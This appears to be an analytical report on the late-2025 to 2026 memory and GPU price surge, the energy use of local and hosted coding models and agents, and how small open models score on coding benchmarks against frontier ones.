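Ordinary PC memory shows the same pattern. The average contract price of a standard chip, an old one-gigabyte design, reached $27.50 in October 2026, up from $26 in September and $2.90 when the series began in 2016. *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports these prices and describes PC demand as weak. *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) notes that October was the nineteenth month in a row in which the chip's price set a record.

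TrendForce expects HBM4, the latest high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Outdated laptop memory now costs about $24 per gigabyte, the low end of that range.

### The price record since late 2025

TrendForce publishes a forecast of contract prices for each quarter, and some articles repeat these forecasts as if they were results. Contract prices are what memory makers charge large customers. "Conventional" DRAM means all DRAM except HBM.

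Forecasts of memory prices can be far off. TrendForce first forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026. In February, a month into the quarter, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast to 90–95%. Prices actually rose 93–98%.

The other figures in the table come from I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), and two Evertiq articles that report TrendForce's data, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Revenue includes HBM.

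| Quarter | Forecast rise in conventional DRAM prices | Actual rise | Growth in DRAM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | n/a | 45–50% | 29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60%, later 90–95% | 93–98% | 81% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | n/a | 59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | n/a | 24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | not yet known | not yet known |

TrendForce's third-quarter forecast was probably too low. It predicted that prices for all DRAM, including HBM, would rise by 8–13%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). In July, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30%. Even if prices had risen by 13%, makers would have had to ship about 10% more memory for revenue to grow by 24.5%, yet TrendForce later named higher prices as the main reason for the growth.

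If the second- and third-quarter forecasts were right, conventional DRAM cost between 5.0 and 5.7 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Data from another research firm, Counterpoint, allow a rough check. DRAM revenue rose 369% over the same year while shipments grew about 4%, according to Counterpoint data reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. That figure includes HBM, which would lower it.

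东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance site, gives larger price increases of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, which TrendForce had collected from various reports. These increases would put prices in the third quarter at more than seven times their level of a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's data. The figures may be accurate for particular products.

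### Cards, computers and servers

Graphics card prices rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (early November 2026). TechSpot looks up the cheapest in-stock card of each model in ten countries, so many buyers will pay more than its figures.

In the United States, the price of the RTX 5050, an entry-level Nvidia card, rose from $310 to $420 in a month, which put it 68% above the official price. TechSpot calls this an outlier, and the card's average price across the ten countries was 41% above the official price. The US increase cut the card's performance per dollar by 26% in a month, while Epoch AI's long-run trend is upward. The card has 8 gigabytes of memory, and its price per gigabyte rose from $39 to $53.

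The shortage is worst for the cards that suit coding models. According to TechSpot, the 32 GB RTX 5090 is in such short supply that the RTX 5080 has effectively become Nvidia's top gaming card. The RTX 5080 has 16 GB of memory, too little to run Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits. Prices of AMD's Radeon cards were rising faster than Nvidia's, so switching to AMD saves less than it did.

Unified-memory computers need a lot of DRAM, so the shortage affects them directly. In February TrendForce forecast that the price of LPDDR5X, the type many of them use, would rise by about 90% in one quarter. At the October price of the standard PC chip, 128 GB of memory would cost $3,520. This is only a rough guide, because LPDDR5X is priced separately and large computer makers negotiate their own prices. In July TrendForce expected all laptop prices to rise as manufacturers used up the parts they had bought at lower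 prices. Some PC brands have also reduced the storage in mainstream models to save money, so buyers may pay more for a computer with less room for large model files.

*AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers were raising server prices by as much as 45% months after customers had signed contracts, and that the cost of server units with a lot of memory had tripled. Financial firms were paying anyway because they valued the computing power highly.

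### What it costs to rent a data-centre processor

Rental prices also rose in 2026, though less steadily. The venture investor Tunguz reports that the hourly price of renting a B200 rose 114% on the Ornn index, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Its premium over the previous generation grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the older chip's price rose 55%, from $2.03 to $3.15. Tunguz links the jumps to the release of new frontier models, but companies release models so often that nearly any price rise will come shortly after one.

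The rental price of a given chip varies. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that rents out GPUs, found H100s from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour in July. In October, when the index of actual deals was at $2.74, the median advertised rate was $3.53, based on 36 listings. Small customers are likely to see advertised rates, while larger ones can negotiate. The price also depends on the length of the commitment, and the indices described in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* track terms from on-demand use to five years.

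Spheron also gives a purchase price of $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100, not including the server. A $30,000 card that lost all its value over five years would depreciate by $0.68 an hour. The rent is several times that because it also has to cover the server, electricity, staff, idle hours and profit.

Higher GPU rents haven't necessarily made models more expensive to use. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid for model use fell 39% in a month when GPU rents rose.

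### Who is protected from the shortage

The biggest buyers have partly protected themselves with long-term agreements. Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year contracts that limit how much suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). By December, price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume customers buy. A South Korean newspaper reported in November that Apple was close to a multi-year deal with Samsung starting in 2027, which may offer similar protection.

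The agreements leave customers without them to bear more of the shortage. TrendForce predicted in July that later increases in server memory prices would fall mainly on these customers, and that customers with agreements would pay more for anything beyond the agreed amount. That is roughly what happened. After signing their contracts, the cloud companies ordered more modules, and these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

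The agreements do not make memory cheap for cloud providers either. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take up 47% of the largest providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows by 50%. If that is right, the providers will spend about 9% less in 2027 on everything else, such as processors, buildings and power equipment. For every $100 of capital spending in 2026, $53 would go on these other items, compared with $48 out of $150 in 2027.

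A local user still needs much more memory per token than a hosted service does. In the earlier examples, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB produced about 50 tokens per second for one person, while an H100 with 80 GB could ideally produce about 500 for 12 people. The RTX 5090 therefore uses about four times as much memory per token when both are busy, and about 40 times as much if it is busy 5% of the time and the H100 50%. The H100 figure is theoretical, so the real gap is probably smaller, but a rise in memory prices adds more to the cost of a local token than to that of a hosted one.

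The shortage hurts local users who still have to buy hardware more than it hurts providers. Someone who bought a suitable card in 2025 pays nothing extra and could probably sell it for more than they expected, while providers have to keep buying as their traffic grows. Small hosting companies and firms that run their own servers are in between, because they share memory among many users but rarely have the bargaining power to get a price ceiling.

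### Forecasts for 2027 and after

Most forecasters expect prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. In November, TrendForce forecast increases for general-purpose DRAM of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would raise prices by 8–31% over the year, on top of the earlier fivefold rise. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

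Consumer memory may get scarcer even if its price levels off. 财联社 reports a forecast that South Korean makers will produce over 20% less PC memory in 2027 than in 2026. Server memory won't be plentiful either, since TrendForce's early estimate was that the supply of standard server modules would grow by only 15–20%. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, but TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. The two forecasts are compatible only if Han's sources are describing a particular part of the market, perhaps the memory left for customers without long-term agreements.

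The research firm IDC expects the shortage to last beyond 2027 in important parts of the market. In the past, high prices led memory makers to build too many factories, and prices then collapsed. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) argues that makers have learned from this and are holding back output, while demand from AI keeps growing.

Prices could plausibly fall earlier. If a 6.3% shortfall can more than double prices, a small surplus could bring them down quickly. Some of the current demand also comes from cloud companies and PC makers stockpiling for shortages they expect in 2027, and they could cut their orders sharply once they feel sure of their supply. PC and phone makers are already close to the most they can pay. Some suppliers asked for increases of 15–20% in talks over fourth-quarter contracts, and 财联社 reports that customers' resistance delayed large deals.

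New supply could come from China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT doubled its revenue from $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.6 billion in the second, and its market share rose from 7.6% to 9.5%. Much of the revenue increase came from higher prices. If CXMT's prices rose as much as TrendForce forecast for the market, it shipped only about a quarter more memory. But EconoTimes reports that most of the factory capacity planned in China should become available within two years. IDC cautions that restrictions on technology exports will continue to limit which manufacturing processes Chinese makers can use.

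An early fall in prices would help anyone who can wait to buy a card. Someone who buys one in December 2026 would own a card that still does the same work but resells for much less.

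## Energy per token and per task

Once someone owns a graphics card, their main running cost is electricity. Power companies charge for it by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy a 1,000-watt machine uses in an hour, which equals 3.6 million joules. For a machine generating text at a steady speed:

energy per token = power in watts ÷ tokens per second

A card that draws 400 watts and generates 50 tokens per second uses 8 joules per token. A million tokens take 2.2 kWh, which costs about $0.38 at $0.17 per kWh, roughly what American households pay.

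Two other common measures are energy per prompt, which covers everything the model does to answer one message, and energy per solved task, which, like cost per solved task, includes failed attempts. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### What a measurement may leave out

Energy figures also depend on which equipment they cover and whether they include the time it sits idle. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete figures from a large provider. It reports that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025.

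| Where the energy went | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

Counting only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 Wh. Even the full figure excludes training, the user's device and the internet connection to the data centre.

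Measuring only the GPU can miss a larger share of the energy used on a small machine than on a large server. Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, measured the energy that AI programs used on three computers. The GPUs used 97% of the energy on a server with H100s, but the CPU and memory used 42% on a workstation with a modest Nvidia card.

### How much of the cost is electricity

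The $4,000 card in the earlier example costs $0.15 an hour if it runs non-stop for three years. At 400 watts, it also uses about $0.07 of electricity an hour, or 31% of the combined cost. This share doesn't depend on the model's speed, because both costs are hourly.

Most personal graphics cards spend far more time idle. The table also includes a case in which the machine stays on and draws 50 watts between jobs.

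| Use of the card | Electricity per million tokens | Card per million tokens | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop | $0.38 | $0.85 | 31% |
| 5% of the time, otherwise off | $0.38 | $17 | 2% |
| 5% of the time, otherwise idling | $1.28 | $17 | 7% |

In the last case, the machine uses more than twice as much energy idle as it does working. That idle energy counts only if the owner would otherwise have turned the computer off. The cost also depends on local electricity prices. At $0.40 per kWh, the electricity for a card that runs non-stop would cost slightly more than the card.

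In a data centre, electricity is a smaller share of the cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Google's total energy use was about 1.7 times what its chips used, and the same ratio would bring the H100 to 1.2 kilowatts. At an assumed business rate of $0.08 per kWh, that costs about 10 cents an hour, or 4% of October's average rent of $2.74 an hour. If the only other cost counted is the chip's depreciation, which was $0.68 an hour in the earlier example, electricity is 12% of the total.

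### Code completion on one GPU

Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured the energy that 25 open models used to complete code on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. They tested the models, which had about 1 to 20 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter. They sampled the GPU's power ten times a second, subtracted the 47 watts it drew when idle, and ran each test three times.

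The models did two kinds of task. In RepoBench, a model gets 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of code and predicts the next line, generating at most 128 tokens. In McEval, it fills gaps in short Python, Java and Rust programs and can generate up to 1,300 tokens.

Alizadeh and colleagues estimate from the RepoBench results that generating one token took as much energy as processing about 121 input tokens. For a model of average size, their regression implies about 7.6 joules per generated token and 0.06 joules per input token. The ratio is imprecise because output length varied little in this test. Based on the standard error of the output figure alone, it could be anywhere from about 30 to 215.

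The ratio also applies only to a GPU that serves one request at a time. CodeGemma 7B generated about 70 tokens per second, which is typical when serving a single user. The gap is much smaller with batching, and Erdil estimated a ratio of only about three to one for a busy provider.

Keeping the cache saves energy for someone running an agent at home. In the example request from late in a session, the model processes 1,600 new tokens and generates 390, so by this ratio generation takes about 97% of the energy. If the machine lost its cache and had to process all 236,500 input tokens again, the request would take almost six times as much energy. That is probably an underestimate, since the study didn't test such long prompts.

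Increasing the context length raised energy use without reliably improving the completions. As the context grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the energy Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B used per generated Python token rose from 1.1 to 2.0 joules, and its predicted lines became slightly less similar to the real ones. The test problems differed between context lengths, so the drop in similarity may not be due to length.

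Small models at low precision often gave the best trade-off between accuracy and energy. The next table shows results for five models, all at 16-bit precision, on the Python part of McEval. The last column shows each model's total energy divided by the number of tasks it solved.

| Model | Energy per generated token | Tasks solved | Energy per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.0 joules | 57% | 0.09 Wh |
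| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.1 joules | 88% | 0.10 Wh |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, a sparse model | 1.6 joules | 74% | 0.12 Wh |
| Granite Code 20B | 7.8 joules | 64% | 0.8 Wh |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.7 joules | 6% | 2.5 Wh |

DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B used the least energy per token but by far the most per solved task. Granite, the largest model, used about eight times as much energy per solved task as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and solved fewer tasks.

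Lower precision saved much more energy on McEval than on RepoBench. After adjusting for model size and token counts, a McEval run used about 41 Wh at 4 bits and about 22 Wh more at 16 bits. On RepoBench, where nearly all the tokens were input, a run used 49 Wh at 4 bits and 3 Wh more at 16 bits. This fits with memory being more of a bottleneck in decode than in prefill, since lower precision reduces the number of bits read from memory.

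### Models of the same size can use very different amounts

Astekin and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on five software engineering tasks, using set-ups that ranged from a single query to a team of four agents. Each of the 1,840 runs covered a whole test set. On the H100 server, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B used an average of 0.569 kWh per run, 6.4 times as much as CodeGemma 7B (0.088 kWh), although the two models are nominally the same size.

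Most of that gap comes from log parsing, a task in which the model turns raw system logs into templates. Qwen used 1.689 kWh on it and CodeGemma used 0.018 kWh. Averaged over the other four tasks, Qwen used only about 1.5 times as much energy as CodeGemma. On code generation, Qwen used 0.061 kWh and CodeGemma used 0.045 kWh.

DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B is a better example for programmers. It used 0.230 kWh on code generation, five times as much as CodeGemma, and solved fewer of the problems (89% against 96%). Yet it used about a fifth less energy per token than CodeGemma in Alizadeh and colleagues' tests, so it probably generated far more tokens. A model's size is therefore a fair guide to its energy per token, especially if one counts only active parameters, but a poor guide to its energy per task.

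Using more agents increased energy use more consistently. Compared with a single query, one agent used 1.2 times as much energy on average, two agents 3.1 times and four agents 6.4 times. The four-agent team did best at finding security flaws, but the single query had the highest average score on the other four tasks. The coding problems came from HumanEval, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work on large codebases.

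### One user and many users

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared local and data-centre chips running the same models. It proposed measuring "intelligence per watt", a model's accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. This measure ignores how long the answer takes. Two chips that run the same model with the same accuracy and power draw score the same, even if one takes twice as long and so uses twice the energy. Accuracy per joule accounts for time, so it is more useful for estimating electricity costs.

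With one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max chip in an Apple desktop. Handling 64 requests together improved the B200's figure by another 11 to 20 times. If the two advantages multiply, a busy B200 is roughly 18 to 46 times as efficient as a Mac with one user. These figures include only the power used by the AI chip or GPU, so cooling and idle servers would reduce the data centre's lead.

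This comparison mostly used single chat and reasoning queries. Batching saves less energy in coding agents' long conversations. In the earlier example, 12 users shared one H100 and together got about 500 tokens per second. At 1.2 kilowatts, that is 2.4 joules per token, compared with 11.4 for a single user at 105 tokens per second. Sharing therefore cuts energy per token by a factor of about five if the power stays the same. With the short conversations in Erdil's example, seven H100s running a larger model would need about 0.6 joules per token.

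### From a chat prompt to an agent session

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is a poor basis for estimating a coding agent's energy use. Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that answers the median prompt. A small number of very long requests hardly affects this figure, but almost all of a coding agent's requests are very long.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, from June to August 2026. The engineer wrote 994 prompts, which would have used about 0.24 kWh in total at 0.24 Wh each. The paper's two main estimates for the whole workload are about 10 kWh and 250 kWh, or roughly 40 and 1,000 times as much.

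Those prompts led to 3,723 model calls in the main conversations. A typical call reused about 153,000 tokens from the cache, processed 800 new ones and generated 390. Calls grew during a session, from an average of 70,000 cached tokens at the start to 372,000 at the end. Anyone reporting a figure per agent request would therefore still have to specify how far into the session the request came.

The two estimates differ mainly in how they count cached tokens. The model still has to read the cached tokens' keys and values for each new token, which takes energy. EcoLogits, an open-source energy calculator, doesn't count any input tokens. The researchers' method can include or exclude the energy used to read the cache.

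| Method | Typical request | Ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits, output only | 0.71 Wh | 9.9 kWh |
| New input and output, cache free | 0.66 Wh | 37 kWh |
| The same, plus reading the cache | 11.5 Wh | 248 kWh |
| Cached tokens counted as new input | 30.1 Wh | 456 kWh |

Counting the cache reads is more realistic than ignoring them, but the 248 kWh estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 105 to 585 kWh across plausible sizes for the Claude models. The researchers validated the method only on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. They say their figures are at or towards the high end of the plausible range.

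SemiAnalysis' costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro provide a rough check, because they come from coding sessions with similarly long inputs and short outputs. Suppose a B300 costs $2 an hour and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Each dollar of GPU time then uses 1 kWh. At $0.037 per million tokens, the engineer's 993 million tokens would take about 37 kWh. At the faster speed of 151 tokens per second per user, the same tokens would take about 120 kWh. Claude may need more or less energy than V4 Pro, but both results fall between the paper's two main estimates.

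Electricity is a small part of what the customer pays on either estimate. The tokens would have cost about $860 at mid-2026 Opus prices, though the actual bill would have been lower because the engineer also used Sonnet and Haiku. At $0.08 per kWh, the higher estimate of 248 kWh costs $20, or 2.3% of $860, and the lower estimate of 9.9 kWh costs less than a dollar. Over a working year, the engineer's use would total 43 to 1,070 kWh, or 0.4% to 10% of an average American household's annual electricity.

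If reading the cache does use most of the energy, users can save a lot by starting a new session for each unrelated task. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that this could at best have cut the total from 248 to 97 kWh.

Some estimates of session energy are based on prices. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes a software project in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 18,655 calls and generated 10 million output tokens in 15 days. Its energy estimate uses another author's figures per token, which assume that energy is proportional to price and that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. For Opus 5.5, a cached token actually costs a twentieth as much. With this method, a provider could appear to save energy just by changing its prices.

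Researchers can measure a local agent's energy use directly. In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a sparse model with about 3 billion active parameters, on a MacBook Pro. The model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and solved 94. Each attempt used 2.7 Wh on average. Including failed attempts, that is 14.4 Wh per solved task, which costs about a quarter of a cent at $0.17 per kWh. The measurement covers the laptop's chips but not the screen or charger losses.

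Failed attempts used 3.0 Wh on average and successful ones 1.5 Wh. Because most attempts failed, failures accounted for 90% of the energy. Pham and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict failure from signs such as the model's confidence in each token. Stopping unpromising runs after the fifth step cut the wasted energy by 18 to 19% while losing less than 5% of the successes. On a laptop, this saving matters more for battery life than for the electricity bill, since a single failed attempt can use 3% of a 100 Wh battery.

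### Where efficiency gains come from

Several kinds of improvement have reduced the energy models need. The measured gains in the table overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total.

| Source of the gain | Size of the gain | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Newer chips | 5.9-fold in 16 months | Accuracy per joule, Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Better models | About 3-fold in 16 months | Accuracy per joule, Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
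| Lower precision | 3- to 3.5-fold | 4 bits against 16, Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Sparse design | 3.8-fold | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B against the dense StarCoder2 15B, energy per token, Alizadeh and colleagues |
| Batching | 11- to 20-fold | 64 requests against one on a B200, Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| Fuller use of machines | 1.4-fold in a year | Gemini prompts, Elsworth and colleagues |

The first two gains combine to about 18-fold in 16 months, or almost 9-fold a year. Intelligence per watt improved much more slowly, by 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. Newer chips explain most of the difference, because they produce answers faster and also draw less power for the same accuracy.

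Lower precision saves energy but reduces accuracy. On one set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B went from 54.5% correct at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits, while its energy use fell 3.2-fold. At 4 bits, it still scored slightly higher than Qwen3-4B did at 16 bits. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at low precision may therefore be better than a smaller one at high precision.

Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, a larger gain than any in the table. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold fall to model improvements and a 1.4-fold fall to fuller use of machines, which together explain almost all of it. But they don't hold answer quality constant. Google has made smaller versions of its models for everyday use, and moving the typical prompt to one of those would lower the median sharply even if no existing model became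 more efficient.

### Whether efficiency lowers total energy use

Total energy use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If energy per task falls to a third and people run four times as many tasks, the total rises by a third. Economists call the extra use caused by greater efficiency a rebound.

Google's total electricity consumption kept growing from 2023 to 2024, according to Elsworth and colleagues, so gains in AI efficiency don't guarantee a lower total. But this growth is weak evidence of a rebound, because Google's data centres do much more than run Gemini, and energy per prompt fell 33-fold over a year that only partly overlaps with the period of growth.

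The move from chat to agents can cancel out even a very large efficiency gain. Google's figures imply that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. In Vartziotis and colleagues' data, the average coding request, together with all the calls that followed it, used about 13 Wh on the lower estimate and 330 Wh on the higher one. A programmer who replaced one chat prompt in 2024 with one agent task in 2026 would probably use more energy. The comparison is rough because the companies and measurement boundaries differ. The agent also does far more work than the chatbot, so energy per unit of useful work may still have fallen.

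Lower electricity costs alone are unlikely to have caused much of the growth in use. If a provider spends 4% of its costs on electricity, halving its energy use would let it cut prices by only about 2%. Smaller models, lower precision and batching lower prices much more because they also save GPU time, so they are the gains most likely to cause a rebound. Where the power supply is the limit, as on a laptop battery or in a data centre that already uses its full grid connection, greater efficiency may let people generate more tokens with the same energy.

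## How well small models write code

Small models need less memory and electricity than large ones, but that only saves money if their code works often enough. There are three common ways to describe how far they are behind frontier models:

- Points are the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark.
- Months are the time since the frontier first reached the score that the small model has now.
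- Task share is the proportion of a programmer's own tasks that each model completes correctly.

A small model's distance from the frontier can look very different when measured in months than when measured in benchmark points. In data that Epoch AI published in August 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits on one gaming graphics card, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' general index. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52, so the small model was just under eight months behind. GPT-5 came out a week after the small model and scored 69, 16 points more.

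Small models can keep matching the frontier of eight months ago without getting closer to today's. If the frontier gains two points a month and small models are eight months behind, the gap is 16 points. If both speed up to three points a month, the lag is still eight months but the gap grows to 24 points. The same thing happens with large open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points above both.

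Task share is the most useful measure for a programmer and the hardest to look up, because it depends on the work:

task share = sum over each type of task of (its share of the work × the model's success rate on it)

### 36 models with the same agent

Zhou and colleagues ran 36 open-weight models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Every model used mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple agent program, with the same prompt, tools and limits, so differences in score should mostly reflect the models. The models came out between mid-2024 and early 2026. Over that period, the best score for a model under 40 billion parameters rose from near zero to 61.2%, achieved by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

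To see where small models fail, Zhou and colleagues compared two models from the same family, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion). The last column of the table shows the models' success rates as numbers of tasks.

| Estimated time for an engineer | Tasks | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.7 | Difference in tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (easy) | 194 | 62% | 77% | About 29 |
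| 15 minutes to an hour (medium) | 261 | 36% | 68% | About 84 |
| More than an hour (hard) | 45 | 2% | 36% | About 15 |

Medium tasks account for about 65% of the difference in tasks resolved between the small model and the large one, and hard tasks for only about 12%, because the benchmark has few hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap is concentrated in the hard tasks, which is true of the success rates, since the small model resolved only one hard task and the large one resolved about 16. The failures on medium tasks are less convenient for a programmer, who can probably recognise a very hard job in advance but will find it harder to tell which half-hour jobs the small model will get wrong.

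The share of tasks a small model can complete depends heavily on how hard they are. At these rates, if 80% of a programmer's tasks are easy and 20% are medium, GLM-4.7-Flash would complete 57% of them and the larger GLM-4.7 would complete 75%. If 20% are easy, 40% medium and 40% hard, GLM-4.7-Flash would complete 28% and GLM-4.7 would complete 57%. The small model therefore goes from completing about three-quarters as many tasks as the large one to about half as many.

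Each model attempted each task once, and there were only 45 hard tasks, so chance alone could easily move the large model's 36% by seven points in either direction. GLM-4.7 also wasn't a frontier model. It scores 145 on Epoch AI's general capability index, nine points below GPT-5.2, which came out the same month. A comparison with the best closed models would probably have shown a wider gap.

GLM-4.7-Flash's overall score works out at about 43%, 18 points below that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another small model. There aren't enough hard tasks to explain that gap, so Qwen3.5-35B-A3B must do considerably better on easy tasks, medium tasks or both. Zhou and colleagues chose GLM-4.7-Flash because they were also testing a cascade, and it finished in fewer steps than the Qwen models.

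### Scores that developers report

The scores developers report for their own models are often higher. Alibaba Cloud's announcement *Qwen3.6-27B*, from April 2026, gives the model 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which people often cite as proof that small models have caught up. That is one point above Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is 15 times as large. A copy of the full score table on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 3bit*, gives 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before Qwen3.6-27B.

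Alibaba ran the test with its internal agent and a context window of 200,000 tokens. Qwen3.6 came out too late for Zhou and colleagues' survey, so there is no direct comparison, but results for the previous generation give some idea of how much the set-up matters. Alibaba reports 75.0% for the dense Qwen3.5-27B, while the highest score for a small model in the survey was 61.2%, from the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Alibaba measured a gap of only four points between the equivalent dense and sparse Qwen3.6 models, so most of the 14-point difference probably comes from the agent, the settings and the survey's two-hour limit on each task.

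Other people's results with Qwen3.6-27B vary even more. Hugging Face's *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder* describes a community-tuned version that resolved 67.0% of the tasks at about 5 bits per parameter and with reasoning turned off. A user's post on Hugging Face, *90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8*, reports that the model ran on consumer graphics cards and scored nine points higher than Claude Opus 4.5. A single score for this model is hard to interpret without a description of the set-up.

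A home user may not be able to reproduce the developer's test set-up. Qwen tested the newer Qwen3.8-27B on several coding benchmarks with a context window of 256,000 tokens. At 64 kilobytes per token, a conversation that long needs about 17 GB of cache. With the 18 GB model file, the total is about 35 GB, which exceeds even the 32 GB on an RTX 5090. A 24 GB card has room for about 64,000 tokens, less than half the length of the median request in the Claude Code sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded. The user can store the cache at lower precision or let the agent shorten the conversation, but either could lower the score.

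### Newer and harder benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is now a poor measure of the gap between small and frontier models, because OpenAI found flawed tasks and memorisation, and the best models have almost no room left to improve on it. Vals AI measured 97% for Claude Opus 5, 20 points above Alibaba's figure for Qwen3.6-27B. Those scores mean failure rates of 3% and 23%, so a programmer using the small model would have more than seven times as many failed tasks to deal with.

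DeepSWE 1.1, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, separates models much more clearly. Qwen3.6-27B resolved 13.3% of its tasks, compared with 77.2% on the older benchmark, so a high score on short bug fixes is weak evidence about longer work. The drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised answers to the older benchmark, since the new tasks are also harder.

The table combines Qwen's results with those in Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026). Thinking Machines is an AI lab founded by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, and Cognition makes the coding agent Devin.

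| Model | Total parameters | DeepSWE 1.1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.3% | Qwen |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 17.4% | Cognition |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 42.2% | Qwen |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 43.3% | Cognition |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 48.2% | Thinking Machines |
| SWE-2 Flash | 276 billion | 60.1% | Cognition |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 63.4% | Cognition |
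| SWE-2 | 2.8 trillion | 73.0% | Cognition |

The companies may have used different agents, so gaps of a few points mean little. Even so, the best small models now score higher than some open models ten times their size, but still 12 to 25 points below the better large ones.

Qwen's own comparison suggests that Qwen3.8-27B came close to Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model released six months earlier, in February 2026, but didn't clearly match it. Qwen3.8-27B scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro and Opus scored 53.4%, but these scores aren't directly comparable because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used the officially reported score for Opus. Qwen3.8-27B also led by 15 points on QwenSWEBench, Alibaba's own benchmark. Opus led by about five points on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and NL2Repo-Bench, in which models generate entire code repositories.

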